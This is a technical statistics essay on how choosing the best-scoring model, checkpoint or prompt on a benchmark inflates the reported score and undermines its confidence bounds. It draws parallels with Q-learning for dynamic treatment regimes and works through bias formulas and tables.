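# Confidence bounds for a model's score when the model was chosen on the same benchmark

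## Reporting the score of a model chosen on the same questions

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers of language models use benchmarks to measure how well a model performs, and often use the same benchmark during development to choose between models or prompts. A team may have several checkpoints of one model (copies saved at different points in training), several prompts, or models from several suppliers. It scores all of them, keeps the one with the highest score, and publishes that score as its measure of performance. The published score is too high on average, and its usual 95% error bar, if reported, contains the true score less than 95% of the time.

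This overstatement is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions. When several firms bid for the same oil lease, each relying on its own estimate of the lease's value, the firm whose estimate errs furthest upward wins. In the benchmark version, the candidates are the checkpoints, prompts, configurations or models being compared, the items are the questions or tasks, and the winner is the candidate with the highest observed score.

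### A score and its error bar

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. A candidate's observed score is a sample mean that estimates its true score, which is its expected score on a new item from that population. When each item is marked right or wrong, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed score and n is the number of items. A candidate that scores 70% on 500 items has a standard error of 2.05 percentage points.

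Part of this noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, and part comes from which questions were drawn. The variances of the two parts add. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example that isolates the second part. Two models with no randomness in their answers take a test of 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. A model that knows the answer to half the population of questions will get 50 out of 100 right, give or take about 5, depending on which questions are drawn, so a lead of two questions is weak evidence that one model is better.

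The ordinary 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 66.0% to 74.0%. A reader who only wants to claim that the true score is at least some value can use a 95% lower confidence bound, which is the score minus 1.645 standard errors, here 66.6%. Both are judged by their coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true score or the bound lies below it. Coverage can fall below 95% even when the model was not selected on the benchmark. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the ordinary 95% interval covered the true score 92.5% of the time on benchmarks of 100 items, because the normal approximation behind it is poor in small samples. That problem is minor with several hundred items, but a better approximation does not fix the loss of coverage caused by choosing the model on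 the same questions.

### What choosing the highest score does

Ten candidates each have a true score of exactly 70% and are scored on 500 items. We assume for now that their errors are independent. Each observed score is right on average, but the highest of the ten is too high on average because, as Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering*, winning and having the largest error are the same event among equals. The selection bias is the expected excess of the winner's observed score over its true score. It equals the standard error times the expected maximum of as many independent standard normal variables as there are candidates. For ten candidates that maximum is 1.54, so the winner's observed score averages 73.15%, which is 3.15 points too high.

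The naive interval, computed as if the winner had been fixed in advance, contains 70% only if the largest of the ten errors stays below 1.96 standard errors, which happens with probability 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. The naive 95% lower bound is below 70% only if the largest error stays under 1.645 standard errors, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A developer who publishes such bounds for winners of contests like this one will therefore be wrong about two times in five. A reader can't detect the problem from the winner's own item scores. As *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) puts it, sorting introduces an effect that "no single-model standard error can capture".

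Independence is the wrong assumption for most benchmarks, however, because all the candidates answer the same items. If the draw happens to be easy, every score goes up together, and luck that everybody shares cannot decide who wins. To see how much this helps, let any two candidates' errors have correlation ρ. For jointly normal errors, each one then splits into a shared part with weight √ρ and a part of the candidate's own with weight √(1 − ρ), a standard decomposition that also appears in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026). Taking the maximum leaves the shared part alone, and the shared part averages to zero. Only the candidates' own parts compete, so

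selection bias = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × expected maximum of the standard normals.

With ρ = 0.8, the factor √(1 − ρ) is 0.45, so the bias in the ten-candidate example falls from 3.15 points to 1.4. The table gives the bias for other numbers of candidates, all with a true score of 70% on 500 items.

| Candidates | Bias, ρ = 0 (points) | Bias, ρ = 0.5 (points) | Bias, ρ = 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
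| 2 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 2.38 | 1.69 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 2.23 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 3.83 | 2.71 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 5.14 | 3.63 | 2.30 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes a benchmark four times as large. Correlation between the candidates' scores also restores some of the coverage. At ρ = 0.8, the naive interval for the winner of ten covers the true score about 91% of the time, and the naive lower bound does so about 85% of the time. Even with this correlation, an easy draw of items can put all ten scores three points too high, and only the standard error accounts for that.

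The correlation ρ between two candidates' scores on the same items equals the correlation between their item-by-item results, so anyone who holds those results can compute it. Miller expects it to be positive even for unrelated models. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found, for many benchmarks, that the difference between two models' item scores varies about as much as one model's item scores do. For two models of similar accuracy, that implies a correlation near 0.5. The correlations that *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, quotes between stronger models are much higher, from 0.91 to 0.94, which would bring the ten-candidate bias below one point. One pair in the same data has a correlation of only 0.07, partly because *ORQA* had removed every item that this pair and a third model all answered correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language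 Models* (2025) offers indirect support for high values among strong models. It measures how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice item pick the same wrong answer, and finds that this agreement rises with the models' accuracy.

Random answering keeps the correlation between near-copies, such as neighbouring checkpoints, from being close to one, so choosing among them can still cause selection bias. In an example of Miller's, the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items, and two thirds of the variance in a single-attempt score comes from the randomness of the answers. Two runs of the same model would then correlate at only one third. A developer who ran that model ten times on 500 items and kept the best run would overstate its score by 2.8 points. Averaging six attempts per item before choosing would cut this to about 1.1 points.

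So far all the candidates have been equally good, which is the worst case for the bias. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse", tabulate the overstatement for three options with independent errors as their true values move apart. When the three are equal, the overstatement is 0.85 standard errors. With one standard error between neighbours it is 0.54, with two it is 0.21, and with three it is 0.07, where the best option is chosen 98% of the time. The bias therefore matters mainly when the gaps between true scores are no larger than the sampling noise in the observed gap. For candidates scoring around 70% on 500 items, that noise is 2.9 points at ρ = 0 and 1.3 points at ρ = 0.8.

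Gaps of that size are common. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Xu and colleagues estimate that the scores of the joint leaders on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues, are overstated by 0.90 points. Checkpoints from one training run, or rewordings of one prompt, are likely to have closer scores than rival products.

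### Three quantities behind one number

Once the candidates differ in true score, a published figure may stand for any of three quantities.

The first is the winner's true score, meaning how well the checkpoint or prompt that the developer kept will do on fresh items. Anyone who will use that candidate needs this score, whether a customer, the team that deploys it, or an assessor who must decide if it clears a threshold. It is an unusual target for an interval because a different sample of items may produce a different winner. Coverage therefore means that the interval contains the true score of whichever candidate won.

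The true score of the best candidate, by contrast, is a fixed property of the list. It matters to someone who wants to know the most the list can offer, for instance the highest true score that any of twenty prompts can get from a model. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies the same problem in randomised experiments. It distinguishes the winning estimate's excess over the winner's true mean from its excess over the best option's true mean. The first minus the second equals the regret, which is the loss from picking something other than the best option. The paper associates the second excess with firms that test challengers against an established default. That seems doubtful, because a firm that switches to a challenger gets the challenger's true value, not that of a better option it failed to pick.

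The third quantity is the average true score that the selection procedure would deliver if someone repeated it on new samples of items. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate automatic prompt search, measuring how well whatever the search returns under a given budget would perform on average when deployed on fresh data. It is the right quantity for comparing two search methods, or for a team that will repeat the selection with every new release.

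In the ten-candidate example, the best candidate's true score, the winner's true score and the average true score of the models the procedure selects are all 70%. These three values differ in a simulation by Xu and colleagues, where two models with independent outcomes have true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse model wins 43.4% of the time, so the winner's true score is 50.0% or 50.5%, depending on the draw, and averages 50.28%. The winning score averages 51.51%, which is 1.23 points above the winner's average true score and 1.01 points above the best candidate's true score. The difference of 0.22 points is the average regret.

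For a point estimate, the winner's true score and the procedure's average call for the same correction, because the procedure's average is the winner's true score averaged over repeated samples. But a lower bound on the procedure's average may be higher than the true score of the candidate that actually won. In this example, 50.2% would be a correct lower bound for the procedure but too high for the worse model. A lower bound on the winner's true score also holds for the best candidate, whose true score is at least as high. A developer who reports a score for a particular model is making a claim about the winner's true score, so the appropriate lower confidence bound is one for that quantity.

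Whether such a bound exists depends on how the candidates were produced. Until we reach the case of candidates shaped by the benchmark itself, we assume a fixed, finite list of candidates, settled before anyone looks at the results. All are scored on the same items, which are drawn independently at random from the population. The candidates' results on an item may depend on one another in any way. Real benchmarks can violate the assumption that items are independent. For example, where several questions share one reading passage, Miller found standard errors up to three times as large as the ordinary ones. Assuming a fixed list also rules out a search that writes new prompts based on earlier scores.

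Statisticians who learn treatment rules from patient data ran into this problem before evaluators of language models did, because their standard estimators take a maximum over treatments. Laber, Lizotte and colleagues (2014) observe in *Dynamic treatment regimes* that the treatments' effects are usually small relative to the noise, so near-ties were the norm. Since the estimated rules were meant to inform clinical decisions, the statisticians needed measures of uncertainty that stay reliable when treatments are nearly tied.

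## Two-stage Q-learning and its match with choosing a model

A dynamic treatment regime is a plan for treating a patient over time, with one rule for each decision. Each rule takes the patient's history (symptoms, earlier treatments, how well they worked) and returns the next treatment. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, define the optimal regime as the one with the highest value, which is the average outcome if the whole population followed the regime. Q-learning, a standard way to estimate the optimal regime, takes a maximum over estimated treatment outcomes, much as a developer takes the highest of several observed scores.

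### A trial with two randomisations

The most useful data for learning a regime come from trials that randomise patients again at each decision. If doctors chose the second treatment, they might give the stronger one to sicker patients, and comparing outcomes would then mix the treatment's effect with that of the patients' condition.

Laber and colleagues illustrate the method with a trial in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The trial first randomly assigned each child to a low dose of methylphenidate, a stimulant drug, or to low-intensity behaviour therapy. From the second month on, teachers' ratings determined each month whether the child was responding. Children who were responding stayed on their first treatment. The trial randomised the others again, either to a stronger version of the same treatment or to the addition of the other one. The outcome was a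 teacher's rating after eight months, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is better.

The analysis covers 138 children, of whom 81 reached the second randomisation. Two first treatments and two second treatments make four sequences, with an average of about 20 children per sequence.

### Working backwards from the second decision

The value of a first treatment depends on what follows it. A drug that does well only when therapy can be added later should be judged by the results of the two together. Q-learning does this by starting from the last decision and working backward.

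Take two stages with two treatments each, coded 0 and 1. H₁ is the patient's history before the first decision and A₁ is the first treatment. H₂ is the history before the second decision, including H₁ and A₁, and A₂ is the second treatment. Y is the final outcome. The Q-functions, named for the quality of a treatment, are

Q₂(H₂, A₂) = expected Y, given H₂ and A₂

Q₁(H₁, A₁) = expected value of max{Q₂(H₂, 0), Q₂(H₂, 1)}, given H₁ and A₁.

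Q₁ is thus the expected outcome of a first treatment if the best second treatment always follows. Neither function is known, so the analyst models each one as

Qₜ(Hₜ, Aₜ) = mₜ(Hₜ) + Aₜ × cₜ(Hₜ), for t = 1, 2.

Here mₜ is the expected outcome for a patient with that history under treatment 0, and the contrast cₜ, which may be negative, is what treatment 1 adds to it. Laber and colleagues use linear functions for both. The estimation has three steps.

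1. Fit the second-stage model to the observed outcomes Y by least squares. This gives the estimates m̂₂ and ĉ₂.
2. Compute for each patient the predicted outcome under the better second treatment, called the pseudo-outcome: Ỹ = m̂₂(H₂) + [ĉ₂(H₂)]₊. The positive part [x]₊ is x when x is above zero, and zero otherwise.
3. Fit the first-stage model by least squares with Ỹ as the response. This gives m̂₁ and ĉ₁.

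The estimated regime gives treatment 1 at each stage to patients whose estimated contrast is positive.

In the ADHD data, the 57 children who never entered the second randomisation keep their observed ratings in step 3, and the other 81 get a prediction. The contrast is the predicted rating for strengthening the current treatment minus the predicted rating for adding the other one. For a child who started on medication and missed some doses, the estimated contrast is −1.54 points on the five-point scale, so the pseudo-outcome is the prediction for adding behaviour therapy, even if the child in fact received a higher dose. For a child who took every dose, the estimated contrast is +0.40, with a 90% interval from −0.37 to 1.26. The pseudo-outcome includes the full 0.40 points, although the data are compatible with no difference between the two treatments.

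At the first stage, the estimated best treatment is medication for children who had taken ADHD medication in the previous year and behaviour therapy for the rest. The 90% interval for the difference between the treatments includes zero in both groups, so Laber and colleagues would leave the first choice to the clinician. *Improving the efficacy and effectiveness of evidence-based psychosocial interventions for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* appears to describe the same trial and reports a clearer result on other outcomes, with the sequences that began with behaviour therapy doing best at reducing disruptive behaviour and discipline referrals.

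### The maximum inside the first-stage error

The second-stage estimates are ordinary regression coefficients, and standard intervals work for them. The first-stage estimates inherit the maximum from step 2. Laber and colleagues separate its effect by splitting the first-stage error, multiplied by √n for n patients, into two terms:

√n × (β̂₁ − β₁) = Sₙ + Σ̂₁⁻¹ × average over patients of (B₁ × Uₙ),

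where Uₙ = √n × ([ĉ₂(H₂)]₊ − [c₂(H₂)]₊).

β₁ holds the coefficients of the first-stage model and B₁ the patient's first-stage predictors. Σ̂₁ is the average of B₁B₁ᵀ, so the second term is what a least-squares regression of Uₙ on those predictors would return. Sₙ is the smooth part. It collects the errors that pass through the regressions without meeting the maximum, and in large samples its distribution is normal with mean zero.

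The distribution of Uₙ depends on the patient's true contrast. If treatment 1 is clearly better for this patient, both positive parts equal their arguments and Uₙ is an ordinary normal error. If treatment 1 is clearly worse, both positive parts are zero and so is Uₙ. If the treatments are equally good, the true contrast is zero and Uₙ is the positive part of a normal error. It can be positive but never negative, so its average is above zero.

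These upward errors do not always distort the comparison of first-stage treatments. With no other predictors, the estimated effect of the first treatment is the difference between the two groups' average pseudo-outcomes. If second-stage ties are equally common, and the contrasts equally noisy, after either first treatment, both averages rise by the same amount and their difference stays the same. The comparison is distorted when one first treatment leads to more ties than the other, as in one of Laber and colleagues' simulated trials, where the second-stage effect was moderate after one first treatment and absent after the other.

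The problem also arises in methods that skip the regression models of the outcome and search directly for the rule with the highest estimated value. Laber and colleagues examine one of these methods, outcome-weighted learning, and find that it poses the same difficulties for inference.

### Two treatments as two checkpoints

Now remove the histories and the first stage. What remains is a trial that assigns each patient to one of two treatments with mean outcomes μ₀ and μ₁. The target is θ = max(μ₀, μ₁), the mean outcome if everyone received the better treatment. The natural estimate puts the observed means in place of the true ones, and Laber and colleagues write it as

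max(μ̂₀, μ̂₁) = (μ̂₀ + μ̂₁)/2 + |μ̂₀ − μ̂₁|/2.

If the treatments are two checkpoints and the patients are benchmark items, this is the winner's observed score, which equals the average of the two scores plus half the absolute gap between them. Suppose one checkpoint answers 350 of 500 items correctly and the other 343, for scores of 70.0% and 68.6%. The average is 69.3% and half the gap is 0.7 points, which add up to the 70.0% that the developer reports. The average is an unbiased estimate of the average of the true scores, so the bias comes from the half-gap. When the true scores are equal, any observed gap is error, and because of the absolute value, half of that error is added to the average whichever checkpoint is ahead.

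The target θ is the true score of the better checkpoint, which may not be the one the developer kept. Remedies designed for θ therefore need a second check before the developer can use them for the kept checkpoint.

### Best prompt first, then best checkpoint

Developers also often choose in two steps, finding the best prompt for each checkpoint and then comparing the checkpoints, each with its best prompt. We derived the match between this procedure and two-stage Q-learning from the formulas above; it is not a result of Laber and colleagues. In *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2025) applied the Q-learning of treatment regimes to language models, but for a different purpose. Their treatments are a model's edits to a text, such as mental health advice, and they want to learn which edits improve the outcome.

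| Two-stage trial | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Patient | Item |
| First-stage treatment | Checkpoint |
| Second-stage treatment | Prompt or setting |
| Outcome | Mark on the item |
| Pseudo-outcome | Checkpoint's best observed score over its prompts |
| Value of the optimal regime | True score of the best checkpoint-prompt pair |

The simplest case has two checkpoints, A and B, each with a default prompt and one alternative. Let μ̂_A be A's observed score with the default prompt and δ̂_A the observed change when A switches to the alternative, and define μ̂_B and δ̂_B likewise. A's best observed score is μ̂_A + [δ̂_A]₊, which has the form of the pseudo-outcome. The first-stage comparison, B's lead over A, is

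(μ̂_B − μ̂_A) + [δ̂_B]₊ − [δ̂_A]₊.

The bracketed difference is smooth and the other two terms are positive parts, as in the split of the Q-learning error. If the alternative prompts make no real difference and both contrasts are equally noisy, the two positive parts have the same average, so they cancel on average in the lead, though each checkpoint's own score is still too high. If nobody tried an alternative prompt for A, A has no positive part to offset B's. On 500 items, with true scores of 70% and a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, B would then lead by 0.52 points on average even though the two checkpoints are equally good.

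With longer lists of prompts the distortion grows. Let A and B both have a true score of 70% with every prompt, and let the developer try 4 prompts on A and 16 on B. The expected maximum of 4 independent standard normal variables is 1.03, and of 16 it is 1.77, as Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note in a model of the same kind of choice. The bias formula from the previous section gives these averages for 500 items:

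| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 4 | 16 |
| True score with any prompt | 70% | 70% |
| Average best observed score, ρ = 0.8 | 70.94% | 71.62% |
| Average best observed score, ρ = 0 | 72.11% | 73.62% |

At ρ = 0.8, B looks 0.68 points better only because the developer tried more prompts on it. Even if A's true score were half a point higher than B's, B's best score would still be higher on average. When all 20 pairs are equally good and equally correlated, each is equally likely to score highest. Since 16 of them belong to B, the highest-scoring pair is one of B's 80% of the time, whatever ρ is.

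The developer publishes the highest of all 20 scores, so each checkpoint-prompt pair counts as a candidate. The selection bias from one choice among 20 candidates is 1.71 points at ρ = 0.8. A correction that counts only the two checkpoints is too small, because it subtracts only 0.52 points.

Equal correlation among all the pairs is a simplification, since the scores of two prompts on one checkpoint are probably more correlated than the scores of two checkpoints. If the correlation is 0.8 within a checkpoint and 0.5 between checkpoints, B's average lead is still 0.68 points, because it depends only on the correlation within each checkpoint. The extra noise between checkpoints lowers B's chance of winning to about 65% and raises the bias of the published score to about 2.0 points.

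Prompts usually differ in quality, so part of the gain from trying more of them is real. In Hu and Tang's model, the candidates' true scores have variance s² and each candidate's error has variance e². On average, a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's observed advantage over the average candidate is real. If s² equals e², B's expected lead over A in the example rises to 0.95 points, and half of it is real. Someone who deploys B with its chosen prompt gets that half. It still isn't evidence that B is the better checkpoint, because trying 16 prompts on A would have brought the same gain.

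Hu and Tang also measured this proportion. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, then chose the best rewrite on one set of items and tested it on others. When they used 16 items to choose, the best rewrite's advantage over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% as large on the other items as on those 16, depending on the model and task. Sixteen items is very few, so the proportion should be larger on a benchmark of several hundred.

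In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) give formulas for the two-step choice, which finds the best prompt for each model and then takes the model with the highest score under its own best prompt. They recommend it because their rankings of five models changed so much after tuning. The rank correlation between the old and new orders (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones) averaged only 0.23 over eight datasets, which supports giving each model its own prompt. They avoided the second-stage bias by tuning the prompts on training and validation items and scoring the models on separate test items, so a prompt's luck during tuning could not raise its test score.

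*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) also kept test items out of prompt optimisation, but then took each of six models' highest test score across five prompting methods. The ranking changed on five of seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% under the standard prompt, while their best scores were 34.7% and 35.3%. Luck can't explain most of Claude's 14.3-point gain, but it could explain the final lead of 0.6 points, since each score has a standard error of 1.5 points on 1,000 items.

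Even with equal numbers of prompts, the bias can differ between models, because it depends on how many prompts score close to the best one. All five of o3 Mini's scores on that benchmark lie within 1.3 points of one another, whereas only three of Claude's are close to its best. If those near-ties were exact and the errors correlated at 0.8, selection would add about 0.8 points to o3 Mini's best score and 0.6 to Claude's.

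Tuning one model's prompts more than the others' can also move it up a leaderboard. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and classification, with about 40 prompts per task. When bge-large got its best prompt on each task and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. The experiment does not separate the real benefit of a better prompt from the luck in picking the highest score, and both raise the tuned model's score.

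### Where the match fails

The two settings differ mainly in their data. A patient in a trial follows one sequence of treatments, and the outcomes under the other sequences remain unknown. Q-learning estimates those outcomes using regression models and assumptions. Wang and Tom list the assumptions, including that every patient had some chance of receiving each available treatment and that one patient's treatment did not affect another's outcome. On a benchmark, every candidate answers every item, so the developer has a complete table with a row for each item and a column for each candidate, and can use column averages instead of regressions.

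This removes a difficulty that Wang and Tom describe. The maximum makes Q₁ a strongly curved function of the patient's history even when Q₂ is linear, so a linear first-stage model is usually wrong. It also makes comparisons more precise. If a single outcome has variance σ², a trial that divides N patients evenly between two treatments estimates their difference with variance 4σ²/N. When two candidates answer the same n items, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. At ρ = 0.8, the trial would need ten patients for every benchmark item to match that precision. Two candidates can still be nearly tied on a benchmark, but only if their true scores are closer together than those of two treatments nearly tied in a trial of the same size.

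The two problems also differ in the number of options. The ADHD trial offers two treatments at each decision, and much of the theory covers only that case. When Laber and colleagues wrote, the soft-thresholding remedy, which shrinks the pseudo-outcome, had no version for more than two second-stage treatments. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's six models and 40 prompts make 240 candidates for a single task. If 240 candidates were equally good and had independent errors, the selection bias would be about 2.8 standard errors, compared with 0.56 for two. With so many candidates, a remedy also has to work without knowing which ones, or how many, are close to the best.

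The order of the two stages matters only in the trial. A doctor learns something between the two decisions, such as whether the child took the medication, and the second rule can depend on it. A developer learns nothing new between choosing a checkpoint and choosing a prompt, so finding the best checkpoint for each prompt and then the best prompt would give the same pair and the same score as the reverse order.

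Finally, a treatment rule can send different patients to different treatments. The language-model counterpart is routing, where a system passes each request to the model likely to answer it best. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a language model trained to predict from a user's request how a set of models would rank on it. SQL queries make up only 0.6% of the requests on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, so the site's overall ranking is a poor guide for someone who mainly writes them. But a developer who reports one benchmark score normally runs one checkpoint with one prompt on every item. Without routing, any two candidates differ by a single contrast over the whole benchmark, so a near-tie between them biases the entire score. In a trial, however, the positive-part term is an average over patients, and only those for whom the treatments are nearly equal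 contribute to the bias.

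## Why the value of the best choice is a non-regular quantity

The error in one candidate's score has nearly the same normal distribution whether its true score is 70% or 70.5%, so a single critical value such as 1.96 works for both. But the distribution of the error in the winner's score depends on how close the other candidates are, and even gaps too small for the data to detect can change it. Statisticians call such a problem non-regular. The biostatistician James Robins raised it for treatment regimes in 2004, and Laber and colleagues cite that work for both the bias and an early conservative interval.

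### The kink at a tie

As before, θ = max(μ₁, μ₂) is the true score of the better of two candidates. If μ₁ is clearly the larger, a small change in μ₁ changes θ by the same amount, and a small change in μ₂ has no effect. At a tie, raising μ₁ by one point raises θ by one point, but lowering μ₁ by one point leaves θ unchanged, because μ₂ is then the maximum. A graph of θ against μ₁ is therefore flat up to μ₂, has a kink there, and then rises with slope one.

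The delta method, the usual large-sample theory for a function of averages, replaces the function by its tangent. The function's error is then a weighted sum of the errors in the averages, and so approximately normal. The maximum of two scores has no tangent at its kink, where the scores are tied. Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, explain that the delta method still gives the limiting distribution if the function has a slope in each direction, even when no single tangent matches all those slopes. If the two scores move by small amounts z₁ and z₂, θ moves by the leader's amount when one candidate leads, and by max(z₁, z₂) when they are tied.

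Now let n be the number of items and μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ the observed scores. The scaled errors √n(μ̂₁ − μ₁) and √n(μ̂₂ − μ₂) approach correlated, jointly normal variables Z₁ and Z₂ with mean zero. The scaled error of the winner's score, √n(max(μ̂₁, μ̂₂) − θ), approaches

- Z₁ if μ₁ > μ₂, and Z₂ if μ₂ > μ₁,
- max(Z₁, Z₂) if μ₁ = μ₂.

When one candidate is strictly best, the error in the estimated best value is normal with mean zero in the limit. When two or more candidates tie for first place, the limiting error is the largest of their normal errors, which has a mean above zero.

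If K candidates have the same true score and independent errors, the naive 95% lower bound for the chosen one lies below that score with probability 0.95ᴷ, as in the earlier ten-candidate example. That is about 90% for two candidates, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. A larger benchmark doesn't raise these probabilities, because the selection bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate.

### The bias formula for Q-learning

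In Q-learning the maximum sits inside the first-stage regression, and each patient has a separate contrast that may or may not be zero. Laber and colleagues derive the resulting bias. In the notation of the previous section, the scaled first-stage error √n(β̂₁ − β₁) has a limiting distribution with mean

Σ₁⁻¹ × E[B₁ × s(H₂) × 1{c₂(H₂) = 0}] / √(2π).

Here Σ₁ is the population value of Σ̂₁, and s(H₂)/√n is the standard error of the estimated second-stage contrast for a patient with history H₂. The indicator 1{c₂(H₂) = 0} is one for patients whose two second-stage treatments are exactly equally good and zero for everyone else.

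The constant comes from the positive part of a normal error, which averages s/√(2π), or about 0.40s, when the error has mean zero and standard deviation s. On average, each tied patient's pseudo-outcome is too high by that amount divided by √n. The rest of the formula is the least-squares regression of these overstatements on the first-stage predictors. Suppose the first-stage model contains only a constant and the first treatment, half the patients are tied after treatment 1, and none are tied after treatment 0. The estimated advantage of treatment 1 is then too high by 0.20 standard errors of the second-stage contrast, which is half of 0.40.

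For two candidates on a benchmark, the indicator is one or zero for the whole comparison. If σ is the standard deviation of one item's mark, then s equals σ√(2(1 − ρ)). At a tie, the formula reduces to the selection bias given earlier, 0.56 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors. Berman and colleagues derive the same value for two independent arms of an experiment.

The formula describes what happens as the sample grows while the true contrasts stay fixed, so that every nonzero contrast eventually becomes large relative to the noise. It therefore gives zero bias if no patient is exactly tied. When the history includes a continuous measurement, such as a severity score, the estimated treatment effect varies smoothly between patients and an exact tie may have probability zero. Laber and colleagues concede that this makes some scepticism about the problem natural. But in a trial of 138 children, or on a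 benchmark of 500 items, many contrasts are still small relative to the noise.

### Letting the gap shrink with the noise

A better approximation keeps the comparison equally difficult as the number of items n grows, by assuming that the second candidate's true score trails the first's by h/√n, where h is fixed. The true gap and the noise in the observed gap then shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays constant. A sequence of true values that approaches a tie in this way is called a local alternative. This assumption makes the large-sample limit resemble the finite benchmark, where a small gap is measured with noise, even though a candidate's true score doesn't actually depend on the benchmark's size.

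Local alternatives also give the definition of regularity. Write μ for the vector of true scores at the tie, h for any fixed vector of shifts, and θ(μ) for the target. An estimator θ̂ₙ is regular at μ if, when the true scores are μ + h/√n,

√n(θ̂ₙ − θ(μ + h/√n))

has the same limiting distribution for every h. A single candidate's observed score is regular, because moving its true score moves the whole distribution of the observed score along with it. The winner's score is not regular at a tie. If the second candidate trails by h/√n, its scaled error as an estimate of θ approaches max(Z₁, Z₂ − h), whose shape depends on h. At h = 0 this is the maximum of two normal errors. As h grows, it turns gradually into the single error Z₁.

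The correct critical value for an interval therefore depends on h. With two independent candidates, an exact 95% lower bound on θ would subtract 1.955 standard errors at h = 0, 1.68 at h = 1, and 1.645 when the leader is far ahead.

### Two candidates, one slightly behind

The bias is easy to work out when the two scaled errors are independent and have variance one. We measure everything in standard errors of a single score and set the better candidate's true score to zero. The observed scores are then Z₁ and Z₂ − h, where h ≥ 0. Let D = Z₁ − Z₂, which is normal with mean zero and variance 2. The better candidate has the higher observed score when D > −h.

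The winner's own error is Z₁ if D > −h and Z₂ otherwise, which is the same as Z₂ + D × 1{D > −h}. The average of Z₂ is zero. The average of D over the outcomes in which it exceeds −h, counting it as zero otherwise, is √2 φ(h/√2), where φ is the standard normal density. So

bias as an estimate of the winner's own true score = √2 φ(h/√2).

The bias as an estimate of the better candidate's true score is smaller by the expected regret. The worse candidate wins with probability Φ(−h/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and its true score is lower by h. Hence

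bias as an estimate of the better candidate's true score = √2 φ(h/√2) − h Φ(−h/√2).

In these units, the last term is Berman and colleagues' closed form for expected regret. If the errors have correlation ρ, √(2(1 − ρ)) replaces √2 throughout. The table also gives the coverage of the naive 95% lower bound for each target under the same normal model.

| h | Bias, winner's own score | Bias, better candidate's score | Coverage, winner's own score | Coverage, better candidate's score |
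|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 91% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |

For candidates scoring near 70% on 500 items, the standard error is 2.05 percentage points. If two candidates' true scores differ by that much and the one with the higher benchmark score is chosen, the published score overstates the chosen candidate's true score by 0.90 points on average, but overstates the higher of the two true scores by only 0.41.

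Coverage differs even more between the two targets. At h = 1 the naive bound is almost valid for the better candidate's true score, but for the winner's own true score it is wrong 9% of the time. The errors come largely from the worse candidate, which needs luck to win. At h = 2 it wins 8% of the time, and in a third of those wins its naive lower bound is above its own true score. A developer who tests a correction only against the best candidate's true score could therefore conclude that a modest gap removes the problem, even though the problem remains for the model about to be released. The average bias is also a poor guide to coverage. Between h = 0 and h = 2 the bias for the winner's own score falls by almost two thirds, but coverage rises only from 90% to 92%.

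### Exact ties and realistic gaps

The problem can arise even when two models' true scores are not exactly equal, as is probably the case for most pairs. The next table applies the bias formula for the winner's own true score to two candidates near 70% whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. Biases are in percentage points.

| Items | Exact tie | True gap of 0.2 points | True gap of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
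| 100 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.09 | less than 0.01 |

A one-point gap gives almost the same bias as a tie on 100 items, but removes most of the bias on 2,000. The objection therefore has some force for large benchmarks and clearly different models, but little for neighbouring checkpoints or reworded prompts. A gap of 0.2 points is hard to distinguish from a tie even on 10,000 items, and it takes about 84,000 items for the gap to reach twice the noise in its observed value.

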